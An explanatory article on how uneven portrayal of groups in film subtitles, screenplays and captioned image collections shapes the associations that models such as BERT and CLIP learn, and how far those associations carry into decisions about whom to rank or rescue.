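# How skewed film and image data shape whom an AI system values, selects or rescues

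## How a model can learn to put some people first without being told to

Training data is skewed when its texts, films or pictures portray groups of people unevenly. Some groups appear more often than others, survive disasters more often, or are described more kindly in captions. AI models learn from this data, and systems built on them crop photographs, rank applicants and answer questions about whom to help. Skew that nobody meant as a judgement could therefore affect whom these systems choose. For example, a system might put a group first because films usually save that group. Researchers have studied parts of this process since at least 2016, usually one at a time.

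### Learning by prediction

Training data is the set of examples that shape a model's behaviour. The model itself is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software hides part of an example and has the model give a probability to each thing that could fill the gap. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable. After an enormous number of these corrections, the formula predicts well without anyone having to write a rule about people.

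Different kinds of model learn to predict different parts of their data. The language models behind chatbots predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, fills in words missing from the middle of a sentence. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer from Film Data* (2022), Bertsch, Oh and colleagues trained BERT further in this way on film subtitles, and the associations it acquired varied with the decade of the films. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, is given a photograph and a batch of captions, and learns to assign the highest probability to the caption that came with the photograph.

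### Two kinds of skew in a thousand scenes

In this invented example, an archive holds 1,000 film scenes, each with one person in danger who belongs to either group A or group B.

| Group | Scenes | Rescue | No rescue | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 480 | 320 | 60% |
| B | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Both | 1,000 | 540 | 460 | 54% |

Frequency skew means that some groups appear in the data more often than others. In this archive, A has four scenes for every one of B's. Portrayal skew means that groups appear in different roles, with different outcomes or beside different words, however often they appear. Here, a person from A is twice as likely to be rescued as a person from B.

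Either skew can exist without the other. If an editor cut group A down to 200 scenes and kept its rescue rate, the groups would appear equally often, but A would still have 120 rescues to B's 60. If the scriptwriters had given both groups a 54% chance of rescue, A would still account for 432 of the 540 rescues because it is on screen more often. In the actual archive, A has 480 of the 540, or 89%. That figure combines the two skews, so it can't be used on its own to work out how much each contributes.

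*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives formal definitions that match this division. "Representation bias" is the largest gap between a group's share of the data and a target share that the analyst chooses. With a target of half and half, the archive's representation bias is |0.50 − 0.80| = 0.30. "Association bias" is the largest difference between how often a label, such as an occupation or in this case a rescue, goes with members of a group and how often it goes with everyone else. For the archive, this is |0.60 − 0.30| = 0.30. The two scores match here only by coincidence. If the analyst instead used the population's makeup as the target, and the population were 80% A, the representation bias would be zero and the association bias would still be 0.30.

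A model can include women more often than men and still describe them in stereotyped ways. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had three language models that are now old, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70b, write biographies and personas for people in many occupations without stating a gender. Women appeared more often than men across occupations, but the wording still differed by gender to a statistically significant degree. Some of the differences followed stereotypes, such as describing women as "compassionate" and "empathetic". Counting how often each gender appears would have missed these differences.

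### What an accurate predictor learns

Now let the training software hide the ending of each scene and have a model give a probability, q, that a rescue comes. A common penalty is −ln(q) when the rescue does come and −ln(1 − q) when it does not, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. Over the scenes with group A the average penalty is

−(0.6 × ln(q) + 0.4 × ln(1 − q)).

The expected log loss is smallest at exactly q = 0.60, where it is 0.673. It rises to 0.693 for a guess of 0.50 and to 0.984 for an overconfident 0.90. For group B, the loss is smallest at q = 0.30.

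A model could also ignore the groups and answer 0.54 for everybody. Its average penalty over the whole archive would be 0.690, against 0.661 for a model that answers 0.60 and 0.30. The difference is small, but training steadily pushes the model toward the lower penalty. The archive holds no information about whose life matters more, and the model learns the group difference only because it improves the predictions.

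The predictor also contains little information about why the rates differ. The scriptwriters might have cared less about group B, or they might have written tragedies to protest the world's neglect of it. The predictor would arrive at 0.30 in both cases. Bertsch and colleagues point out that writers of real scripts may use a stereotype as satire or to raise awareness, and that a model trained on the script will probably not capture that intent.

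The result depends on the simplifying assumption that the group is the only useful clue, but real scenes contain many others. If the B characters are mostly far out at sea, a good predictor may use the distance to shore, and the gap between two people at the same distance could shrink or vanish. Frequency skew also matters because, if the archive is a sample from a larger body of film, the model's estimate is less precise for the group with fewer scenes. B's rate, based on 200 scenes, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, while A's, based on 800, has a standard error of less than 2.

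### Embeddings and the association test

A trained model represents each word or image by an embedding, a list of numbers that places related items close together, rather than by a table with entries such as 0.60 and 0.30. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, gives each of 2.2 million words a list of 300 numbers computed from 840 billion words of web text. How close two GloVe embeddings are reflects how often the words occur near each other, which is one form of co-occurrence. CLIP places pictures and words in the same space, so software can compare a photograph directly with the word "rescued".

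The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers when each is treated as an arrow. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. If pictures of one group lie closer to the word "rescued" than pictures of another group do, the model associates the first group more strongly with rescue.

An association test turns such differences into an effect size, usually written d:

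d = (mean similarity for group A − mean similarity for group B) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, use this form to measure how strongly CLIP connects social categories with pictures of women or of men. To see it work, take four pictures from each group and invent their similarities to the word "rescued":

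- Group A: 0.30, 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, with a mean of 0.27.
- Group B: 0.26, 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, with a mean of 0.23.

The means differ by 0.04. The standard deviation of all eight numbers is 0.03. So d = 0.04 ÷ 0.03, or about 1.33.

When the two groups are the same size, d can be at most 2, which happens when all the pictures within each group have the same similarity and only the groups differ. A value of 1.33 is therefore high, even though the similarities themselves differ only slightly. If every distance from the overall average were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.33. It measures how cleanly the two groups separate. It cannot be converted back into rescue rates and does not show how a system would treat anyone.

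Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) first developed the test for words in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapting it from a psychological experiment that times how quickly people pair concepts. They scored each word by subtracting its mean similarity to a set of unpleasant words from its mean similarity to a set of pleasant ones, then compared the scores of two sets of words. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects (d = 1.50), a harmless association, but names common among European Americans also scored as more pleasant than names common among African Americans (d = 1.41). In a related test on 50 occupations, scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in each job.

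The same procedure found a harmless association, a prejudice and a labour statistic in the same embeddings. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that even an unbiased algorithm will produce bias from human text, because "bias is the regularities discovered". They argue that prejudice differs from other regularities only in its harmful consequences, and that no algorithm can identify it from the data alone.

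GloVe gives each word one fixed embedding. Current language models compute a new embedding for a word in each context, so its associations are less stable. An, Baumler and colleagues found in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* that the gender these models associate with a first name follows real statistics about the name, and also shifts when a stereotypically male or female occupation appears with it.

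### From prediction to priority

A priority is an output that puts one person ahead of another, such as a higher rank, an earlier place in a queue, a crop that keeps one face and cuts out the other, or a choice of whom to save. A model that gives two people rescue probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 has forecast how scenes end, but it has not set a priority. The forecast becomes a priority only when some system treats "likely to be rescued" as "should be rescued".

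A designer can make that substitution directly. For example, a coastguard program with one boat and two people in the water, one from each group, might send the boat to whoever has the higher score. The person from A then comes first every time, so a gap of 60 to 30 in the scores becomes 100 to 0 in who gets the boat. Another designer could send the boat to the person from B, reasoning that somebody else will probably reach the person from A. Both programs use the same prediction, and the order of rescue comes from a rule that the designers added.

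A language model can turn a record of what people did into a view about what is better, even if no designer tells it to. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024, about a country with two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment the prompt reported that people prefer 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger sum, so these reports don't show which currency people like. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid out in either. They still favoured the currency that people had "preferred".

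In a companion experiment, where the reports did show a real preference, the models followed it less as following it became more expensive, so the copying has limits. The behaviour was also given in the prompt and concerned money. The result is still a fairly clean example of models treating what is done as better, but it would take a separate test to show whether they do the same with choices about lives after learning from film.

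People often answer differently when asked whether something has a certain feature and when asked whether it breaks a rule about that feature. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple codes, such as a dress code and a school-meal policy, and had 20 people in each of two conditions label every item. One group answered factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and software then applied the rule. The other group saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Applying the rule to the factual labels produced more violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and online comments. Models trained on the factual labels were also harsher than human judges in all four settings. The factual labels were a poor substitute for people's judgements even though the codes depended only on those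 facts.

Most chatbots also go through preference tuning, which trains them further toward answers that human raters approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models with and without this tuning. In games of several rounds, where people bluff and retaliate, the untuned models predicted human choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the tuned models predicted better by about four to one. Shapira and colleagues interpret this as a shift from what people do toward what people endorse. In their games, "normative" often means the textbook solution rather than the fair one, so the result does not show which way tuning would move a choice between two people in danger. It does suggest that the rates in the original data are no longer the only influence on the answer.

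### The chain the evidence has to support

The claim that skewed films or pictures lead a system to put some people first depends on four linked steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The archive shows what that would mean in practice.

1. **Contents of the data.** Someone counts the scenes and finds 800 against 200, and rescue rates of 60% and 30%.
2. **Learned association.** The trained model gives A a higher probability of rescue, or an association test finds pictures of A closer to "rescued".
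3. **Enlargement.** The model's output is more skewed than its data, for example 75% against 20%. The usual name for this is bias amplification. A decision can go wrong without it, but it makes the later harm larger.
4. **Use in a decision.** A paired test presents two cases that are identical except for the person's group, and the system ranks or treats them differently.

Evidence for one step in this process does not prove the next. The connection between the training data and the associations a model learns is fairly strong, at least for gender. Girrbach and colleagues could predict 60 to 70% of the gender bias in two kinds of image model from simple co-occurrence counts in the data.

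Whether these associations affect a model's decisions is much less certain. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared association-test scores with unfairness in working language systems and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. One reason was that the two measurements used different words. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) matched the word lists, the correlation became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed near zero for detecting hate speech. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for bias from the original training and bias in later tasks, and found that the first can carry over into the second in newer language models.

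The most direct recent test, however, found no reliable link between the status a model associates with a name and the decisions it makes. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models using Chilean surnames that signal high or ordinary social status. The models first divided 100 probability points among status levels based on a surname alone. They then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, but its decisions hardly differed between the two groups. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a detectable tilt toward elite names. The tilt was small, and the model had one of the weakest status associations. Across models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, well within what chance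 would produce (p = 0.633).

Abdullah X acknowledges that eight models are too few to measure that correlation reliably. The applicants also came with a full set of relevant evidence, which gave the models a better basis for deciding than a surname. Abdullah X allows that even a weak association might change a decision that leaves more unspecified. A choice between two strangers in the water leaves almost everything unspecified if nothing is known about either except the group they belong to.

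## Films: who appears, what happens to them, and what models learn from it

Popular films have about two male characters for every female one, and that ratio has changed slowly over two decades. Films also give men and women somewhat different things to do, although several well-known statistics on this mostly reflect the larger number of men. A model trained on film subtitles picks up only part of either pattern, because subtitles record what characters say but almost nothing of what they do.

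### Who is on screen

Two research groups in California count the characters in each year's 100 top-grossing films in the United States. Lauzen (2026) of San Diego State University found in *It's a Man's (Celluloid) World* that girls and women had 38% of the speaking roles in 2025. They had 36% of the major roles (those that appear in more than one scene and are instrumental to the story). The Annenberg Inclusion Initiative at the University of Southern California (USC) put the female share of speaking roles at 33.6%, according to TheWrap's *Only One-Third of Speaking Roles in 2025's Top Films Were Women* (2026).

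| | San Diego State | USC |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum speech to count | One line | One word |
| Characters counted | Over 1,900 (2025) | 4,401 (2024) |
| Female share of speaking roles, 2025 | 37.5% | 33.6% |
| Films led by a girl or woman, 2024 | 42% | 55% |
| Films led by a girl or woman, 2025 | 29% | 39% |

The counting rules may explain some of the difference in speaking roles. Lauzen includes every character who speaks at least one line. Smith (2020), who leads the USC group, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that a single word is enough, and called this "a very low bar". USC therefore counts many more people per film, with a total of 4,401 for the films of 2024 (USC Annenberg, *DEI is DOA*, 2025). If Lauzen's 1,900 characters were a subset of a similar USC total, about 31% of the other 2,500 would need to be female to produce USC's figure.

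That could be so if the guards, drivers and soldiers who say only a word or two are mostly men, but this is a guess, and Lauzen's figures don't support it. Women have a slightly smaller share of the major roles than of all speaking roles in that count, so men don't hold a larger share of the minor roles than of the major ones. The lists of films also differ, since Lauzen leaves out international films and re-issues.

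The difference in the figures for leading roles is easier to explain, because the two groups define female-led films differently. Lauzen counts films with only female protagonists and puts those with mixed casts in a separate "ensemble" category, which made up 18% of films in 2025. The Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Hollywood Moves from Leading to Falling Behind on Gender Equality* counts any film with a girl or woman as lead or co-lead. Both groups recorded a steep fall from 2024 to 2025. With only 100 films a year, a few productions can change these figures substantially. The shares of speaking roles are much steadier.

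The results for race differ from those for gender. TheWrap reports that 41.5% of speaking or named characters in 2025 came from underrepresented racial or ethnic groups, which USC treats as proportional representation. That judgement depends on the baseline, the distribution used to decide whether something is skewed. USC's report from the previous year put these groups at 41.6% of the US population. A 2026 report from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) put people of colour at 45.2%, according to The Washington Times (2026), which would leave the same films almost four points short. Representation also varied widely between groups. Of the 100 films, 46 had no Hispanic or Latino character, 30 had no Black character and 26 had no Asian character.

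The source of the films also matters. In cinemas, the number of top-100 films with a lead or co-lead from an underrepresented racial or ethnic group rose from 26 in 2024 to 34 in 2025. UCLA found that the share of leads of colour in streaming films fell from 51% to 36% over the same period. The two research groups may define a lead differently, but a training set built from 2024 streaming films would have had roughly twice the share of leads of colour as one built from that year's top cinema films.

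Disability shows one of the widest gaps between film characters and the US population. In USC's count for 2025, 2.8% of characters had a disability, compared with USC's figure of 27.7% for the population.

Age and gender together also produce a strong skew. In Lauzen's count, 27% of female speaking characters were 40 or older, against 60% of male ones. Because there are also more male characters overall, women 40 or older make up about 10% of all speaking characters and men of that age about 37%. Among major characters aged 60 or older, men outnumber women by about six to one. Counting by gender alone or by age alone would miss most of this skew.

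The scenes from which a model could learn about danger and rescue presumably cluster in action and adventure films, where USC found that women had 30.4% of speaking roles, compared with 38.7% in comedies. Film archives also include many older films, in which women probably appear less often than in the films of 2025. Lauzen's figure for women's share of speaking roles was 28% in 2002, ten points lower than now.

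In the 2025 films with at least one woman director, women had 48% of speaking roles, compared with 36% in films directed only by men. Studios may hire women to direct stories that are already about women, so this difference doesn't show that hiring a woman director changes the cast. Very few films had a woman director, and only nine of the directors in USC's top 100 were women.

### Roles, speech and action

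Some figures that look like portrayal skew are mostly frequency skew. Lauzen reports that 62% of the leaders among major characters in 2025's films were male, but so were 64% of all major characters. Overall, 18% of major characters were leaders, which works out to about 19% of the women and 17% of the men.

The kind of leadership differs by gender. Men were 88% of the leaders of criminal groups and 88% of blue-collar leaders, but only half of the leaders of social groups. The figures for work and marriage also show a skew in how characters are portrayed, because each is a percentage of one gender's own characters and so doesn't depend on how many men and women appear. Viewers could tell what job 75% of the male speaking characters had, compared with 63% of the female ones. Marital status was known for more of the women (46%) than the men (35%).

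*You Talkin to Me?* (2026) examined 2,532 interactions in film screenplays in which one character addresses another. Men speaking to men made up 40.2% of them, and women speaking to women made up 6.7%. These figures suggest that men dominate as listeners as well as speakers. The paper presents this as an extension of earlier findings that men are overrepresented on screen, including a large computational analysis of Hollywood film by Bamman and colleagues in 2024.

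Men were 67% of the speakers and 67% of the listeners. The right-hand column below shows the numbers those shares alone would produce if the speaker's gender were unrelated to the listener's.

| Speaker and listener | Observed | Expected from the shares alone |
|---|---|---|
| Man to man | 1,019 | 1,129 |
| Man to woman | 677 | 567 |
| Woman to man | 667 | 557 |
| Woman to woman | 169 | 279 |

Men therefore speak to each other a little less than their numbers predict, but women speak to each other about 40% less often than expected (bottom of the table). Some of that gap may come from the makeup of casts, because the only woman in a group of men has no other woman to talk to. Whatever the cause, a model trained on these scripts would get many examples of women talking to men and very few of women talking to each other.

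Researchers have also studied which characters act and which are acted upon. In 2017 Sap and colleagues studied films with a lexicon that marks verbs by the power and agency they imply. In an invented example, the verb in "she obeys him" implies that he has power over her. Martinez, Somandepalli and Narayanan (2022), in *Boys don't cry (or kiss or dance)*, summarise this and related work as showing that writers usually give female characters more positive language but less agency and power.

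Martinez and colleagues then turned from dialogue to scene descriptions, which tell a screenplay's reader what will happen on screen. They took 1.2 million sentences from 912 scripts dated 1909 to 2013. People labelled a sample of the sentences, and the researchers used those labels to train a BERT-based model to identify each action's agent (who performs it) and patient (the person it happens to). They then used software to estimate each character's gender from cast lists, names and pronouns.

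Excluding neutral and unknown cases, women were 32.2% of the agents and 33.7% of the patients. Martinez and colleagues take the larger number of male agents as support for the view that films give men more agency, but most of that surplus again reflects the larger number of men. The balance between acting and being acted on differs fairly little by gender. The scripts contain 64 actions done to women for every 100 actions by women, and 59 done to men for every 100 by men.

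After allowing for film genre and how common each action is, Martinez and colleagues found 60 actions for which the gender of the character acted on made a significant difference. Characters in these scripts are more likely to kidnap, drug, hassle or look at a woman than a man. They are more likely to shoot a man, which Martinez and colleagues suggest may simply reflect how often men appear in scenes with guns.

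These findings depend on software that makes a fair number of mistakes. The model scored 73 out of 100 at finding patients, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. In a hand check of 400 character names, the gender guesses were right 75% of the time. These errors matter more for rare verbs than for the totals, because a few misread sentences could change the result for a rare verb.

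*Victim or Perpetrator?* (2020) identified victims and perpetrators in violent lines from film scripts and found that the pairings varied with characters' race as well as gender. Its overall test shows that the pairings differ, but not that any particular group fares worse. The software that sorted lines by level of violence also scored only 0.61 out of 1.

Novels are a useful comparison because they offer far more text and allow a better correction for who the main characters are. *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)* (Stuhler, 2024) extracted who does what to whom from 87,531 works of fiction. In relationships between a man and a woman, the man performed 53.6% of the actions and the woman 46.4%. The gap nearly halved over the period, but men's share of villainous acts, such as killing and abusing, stayed almost as high as it had been in the nineteenth century, and the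 victims were typically women.

Stuhler found that only 18.7% of the portrayal gap in books exists because men are more often central to the plot. It would be worth knowing whether the same is true of films. The most one-sided verbs also describe actions close to rescue. Men "lift" women much more often than women lift men, and women "cling to" men and "lean against" them.

### Deaths and rescues

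Records of on-screen deaths are the closest thing to a large record of who survives in films. *Misrepresentation of Overall and By-Gender Mortality Causes in Film* (Beauregard, 2025) uses 68,535 entries from Cinemorgue, a wiki where film fans record these deaths, for films from 1895 to 2023. Software inferred gender from the actors' names and classified 42,458 deaths as men's and 17,451 as women's, so women account for 29% of the classified deaths.

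We have to adjust that figure for the number of male and female characters to compare their chances of dying. USC found that women had 29.9% of speaking roles in 2007 and 33.6% in 2025. If the films in Cinemorgue had the 2007 share, a female character would be about 4% less likely to die than a male one. With the 2025 share, she would be about 19% less likely. Both are rough estimates, because the wiki covers many countries and more than a century, and its contributors choose which deaths to enter. But they suggest that more male characters die mostly because there are more of them.

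The difference is clearer in the causes of death. Women account for 40% of suicides and 39% of fatal accidents on film, well above their 29% share of all film deaths. Beauregard compares these figures with US death records for 2021, in which women accounted for 20% of suicides and 33.5% of accidental deaths. For heart disease, the conclusion depends on the comparison. Women account for 26% of these deaths on film and 45% in real life, so Beauregard finds them underrepresented, but 26% is only slightly below their 29% share of all film deaths.

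There is much less evidence on race. USC Annenberg's *Asians and Pacific Islanders are erased, silenced, and stereotyped in popular films* reports that just over a quarter of Asian and Pacific Islander characters in the top 100 films of 2019 die by the end, all but one of them violently. This rate very probably comes from a close study of 79 characters in primary and secondary roles, not from every such character who speaks. In the same passage, the share of characters who faced insults or disparagement on screen is 41.8%, which fits a sample of that size because 33 out of 79 is 41.8%.

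A quarter of 79 is about 20 deaths. USC Annenberg gives no death rate for white, Black or Latino characters in similar roles in the same films, so we can't tell from this number whether Asian characters die more often than others. Major characters in action films might die at that rate whatever their race. The finding is still a fair description of what viewers saw in 2019, and the same deaths would be in the training data of a model trained on those films.

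Even fewer studies count rescues. The Geena Davis Institute's *See Jane 2019* (2019), a study of on-screen stereotypes, recorded whether characters in popular films were rescued and whether they died. Such counts need careful handling because only characters in danger can be rescued. In an invented set of films with 100 women and 100 men, suppose 20 women are in danger and 12 of them are rescued, while 10 men are in danger and 6 of them are rescued. Then 12% of all the women are rescued, twice the men's 6%, even though women and men in danger have the same 60% chance of rescue.

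To show that film characters from one group are more likely to be rescued than those from another, researchers would have to count the characters in danger and record what happens to each. It would also help to record who rescues them. The studies of kidnappings, shootings and deaths come close but don't measure this. The claims that men usually rescue women in films, or that endangered characters from some groups are more likely to die, are therefore inferences from related evidence, though they may well be right about particular genres.

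### What reaches a model as text

Film text enters training sets mainly as subtitles and screenplays. OpenSubtitles is a collection of subtitle files that, according to Bertsch and colleagues, covers about 400,000 films, most of them apparently American. Developers have used it to train translation and conversation systems because film dialogue imitates natural speech and is much cheaper to obtain than transcripts of real conversations. Screenplay collections, such as the 912 scripts that Martinez and colleagues used, are much smaller but include scene descriptions and character names.

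A model can learn much more about these patterns from screenplays than from subtitles. If a man pulls a woman from a burning car, the screenplay describes who pulls whom and whether she lives. The subtitle file may contain only "Give me your hand" and "Hold on", without showing who is speaking, because subtitles don't mark a speaker's gender and often leave out the name. A model trained on subtitles would pick up little of the two-to-one ratio of men to women on screen and almost none of the kidnappings and deaths. It would mainly learn how characters talk about other people. Systems trained on video also receive the pictures.

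Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*, call mainstream film one of the richest sources of cultural content that AI systems learn from, but they don't measure what share of any current model's training text comes from film. That share matters because a model also learns from the rest of its training text, which could reinforce a pattern from film or cancel it out.

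### FilmBERT: a model for each decade of cinema

Bertsch and colleagues tested what film dialogue adds to a language model. They took BERT, which was originally trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books, and trained it further on OpenSubtitles to produce FilmBERT. They also split the subtitles by decade and trained a separate copy of BERT on each part, producing 11 more models, from FilmBERT-1910s to FilmBERT-2010s.

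A version of the association test that works on whole sentences measured the models' gender associations. Its three comparisons set careers against family life, mathematics against the arts, and science against the arts. Each comparison was run once with gendered names and once with gendered words such as "woman", making six tests per model. Before the film training, BERT had shown no significant association on any of the six.

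The models for the 1910s and 1920s each showed significant associations in the stereotyped direction on five of the six tests. Later models showed fewer and generally weaker ones. The table gives the average, lowest and highest of the six effect sizes for each decade. A positive number means male names or words lie closer to careers, mathematics or science.

| Decade of films | Average effect size | Lowest to highest |
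|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.67 |
| 1920s | 0.59 | 0.28 to 0.84 |
| 1930s | −0.34 | −1.10 to 0.08 |
| 1940s | 0.12 | −0.22 to 0.44 |
| 1950s | 0.19 | −0.07 to 0.63 |
| 1960s | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.59 |
| 1970s | 0.00 | −0.48 to 0.56 |
| 1980s | −0.07 | −0.70 to 0.36 |
| 1990s | 0.05 | −0.72 to 0.51 |
| 2000s | −0.15 | −0.65 to 0.57 |
| 2010s | 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.53 |

After the 1920s, the averages mostly fluctuate around zero. The link between female names and family life was the most persistent and was still large in the model for the 2000s. Bertsch and colleagues also found slightly more evidence after 1950 of a "double bind", in which a model associates women who are competent at work with being less likeable. They suggest this may reflect the growing number of women in workplaces, on screen and off.

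The sudden change at 1930 is harder to interpret. Bertsch and colleagues offer two possible reasons: sound gave films far more dialogue, and Hollywood adopted the Hays Code, a set of moral guidelines that discouraged social commentary. Writers working under the code may have stopped discussing whether women belonged outside the home, which would leave a model with fewer explicit statements to learn from. This could explain why the association faded, but not why female words ended up closer to mathematics than male ones, with an effect size of −1.10.

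Chance may have affected these results. Bertsch and colleagues trained one model for each decade, so we can't tell how much the numbers would change if they repeated the training on the same films. The two decades with the clearest stereotypes also fall in the silent era, when filmmakers kept on-screen text to a minimum, so those models probably had the least text to learn from. By chance alone, about three of the 66 gender tests would be significant at the usual 5% threshold. Ten of the twelve tests for the first two decades were significant, which is still far more than three, even though tests on the same model aren't independent of one another.

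The racial results have a different weakness, which is that the test can miss racism in older films. Measured racial bias generally rose after the 1960s, and several of the later models showed the "angry black woman" stereotype, which the original BERT did not. Bertsch and colleagues warn strongly against concluding that earlier films were less prejudiced. Films before the 1960s were more likely to use racial slurs for Black characters than terms such as "African American", and the test includes only the latter. A model can't learn a measurable association from films that rarely use the tested terms, so the most openly racist films could produce the lowest bias scores.

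A comparison unrelated to gender or race gives some evidence that the decade models reflect their period. Bertsch and colleagues measured how much more pleasant musical instruments seemed than weapons in each model. The difference was largest after the First World War, smallest during and just after the Second, and grew again in the Vietnam era. This roughly follows Hollywood's history of patriotic and anti-war films.

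The experiment also produced an unexpected result. The researchers gave BERT and the FilmBERT trained on all decades thousands of unfinished sentences about a person with a stated gender or sexual identity, a disability, both or neither, and each model filled in the last word. They then put that word into a plain sentence about "the person" and used software to score whether its tone was positive or negative. They had predicted that training on film would make the answers about gender more negative.

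Instead, FilmBERT's answers were more positive than BERT's. The average score rose from −0.0021 to 0.0006 (p = 0.001) for sentences that mentioned a gender, and from −0.0020 to almost exactly zero for those that mentioned both a gender and a disability. For a sentence about how a lesbian person in a wheelchair feels, BERT's predictions included "uncomfortable", "isolated" and "helpless". FilmBERT's included "right", "good" and "great", but also "dangerous" and "suspicious". The changes are statistically clear, especially for the combined sentences, but tiny on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.

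Bertsch and colleagues think that BERT was more likely forgetting than unlearning a prejudice when it was trained on films. Films tend to show a character's gender or disability, so characters rarely mention it, and a model trained on dialogue gets little exposure to those words. Some of the other answers fit this explanation. When completing a sentence about what "the intersex deaf person" develops, BERT gave words like "autism", "speech" and "hearing", while FilmBERT gave "easily", "rapidly" and "successfully", which would suit almost anybody.

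FilmBERT is good evidence that film dialogue can change a model's associations, but it is a fairly extreme case. Each model's final stage of training used only film subtitles, and BERT is far smaller than current models. None of the tests contained words about danger, rescue or survival, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on film dialogue comes to expect that some people will be saved and others won't.

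### A survey of film characters

Chi and colleagues tried a newer method that more closely reflects what characters do. They built simulated versions of 734 leading characters (484 male and 250 female) from 160 American films from 1990 to 2019. They extracted an average of 180 lines of dialogue and 133 descriptions of actions per character. A language model then wrote 15 short notes on each character, five each in the role of a psychologist, a linguist and a sociologist.

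OpenAI's GPT-5-mini received the notes and predicted how the character would answer three questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. The questions were whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, whether men make better political leaders, and whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl. Chi and colleagues compared the predicted answers with those of real Americans over the same three decades.

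The simulated women rejected all three statements more strongly than the simulated men did. The reported test statistics suggest gaps of roughly 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a difference in attitudes. Real men and women differed only modestly. Chi and colleagues conclude that stories exaggerate gender differences, perhaps because writers give admirable views to heroes and objectionable ones to villains. If so, film text would be more polarised than the society it depicts even before a model learns from it.

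Overall, the characters were more egalitarian than real respondents about political leaders (by 0.77 points on a five-point scale) and university (by 1.21 points), but less egalitarian about jobs (by 1.57 points). It is hard to see why films would push attitudes so far in opposite directions on such similar questions, so the wording of the items or GPT-5-mini's response tendencies may have contributed.

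The characters' answers also varied more from decade to decade than real people's did. This may be true of films in general, but the sample has only about 50 films per decade, so a few unusual scripts could move the average. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the variation may depend on which characters they sampled. They also note that characters from the same film aren't independent, so their tests probably make the results look more certain than they are.

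The most important problem is that GPT-5-mini's answers also reflect associations it learned in training. The prompt included each character's name and age and the year of the film, and most first names reveal a gender. This weakens Chi and colleagues' argument that the gap must have come from the characters' behaviour because the prompt didn't state their gender. Many of the films are also popular enough that their characters may have appeared in the model's training data. Chi and colleagues accept that the answers mix the content of the scripts with the model's prior associations, and that they can't yet separate the two.

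One control would be to ask GPT-5-mini the same questions but give it only the name, age and year, without the script notes. If the gap stayed as wide, it would have come from what the model already associates with men's and women's names. If the gap shrank, the amount it shrank would roughly measure what the films contributed. Chi and colleagues list this test as future work.

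## Image collections: who is pictured, with which words, and how much passes into models

Unlike film subtitles, captioned photographs pair words with a view of the people in the scene. Developers train image models on hundreds of millions of these pairs, mostly gathered from web pages. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in one such collection and tested how well the gender balance of the people pictured with each word predicts the gender that models associate with it. The match is fairly close. The collection is also clearly skewed by race, but their test couldn't show how much of that skew passes into models.

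### How CLIP learns from pairs

CLIP has two parts, one that turns a picture into an embedding and one that does the same for a text. They are trained together by contrastive learning. Each training step compares every picture in a batch with every caption in it, then adjusts the parameters to move the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

For picture i, the penalty is

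−ln( exp(vᵢ·uᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ ÷ τ) ).

Here vᵢ is the picture's embedding, uⱼ is the embedding of caption j, and vᵢ·uⱼ is their cosine similarity. The sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. A second penalty compares each caption with all the pictures in the batch, and training reduces the average of the two penalties.

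Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.27 and 0.25 to two others. With the temperature τ at 0.01, the model gives the right caption a probability of 95%, and a caption becomes 2.7 times as probable as another if its similarity is just 0.01 higher.

The wrong captions in a batch are a random sample of the collection, so a common caption often turns up as a wrong answer. A good score therefore has to allow for how common each caption is. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates a proof that the best possible score is

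score(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ] + a constant,

where the score is the similarity divided by τ. The top of the fraction is how often picture x and text y occur as a pair, and the bottom is how often they would do so by chance. The logarithm of this fraction is called pointwise mutual information. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) and *OODBench* (2026) derive the same result.

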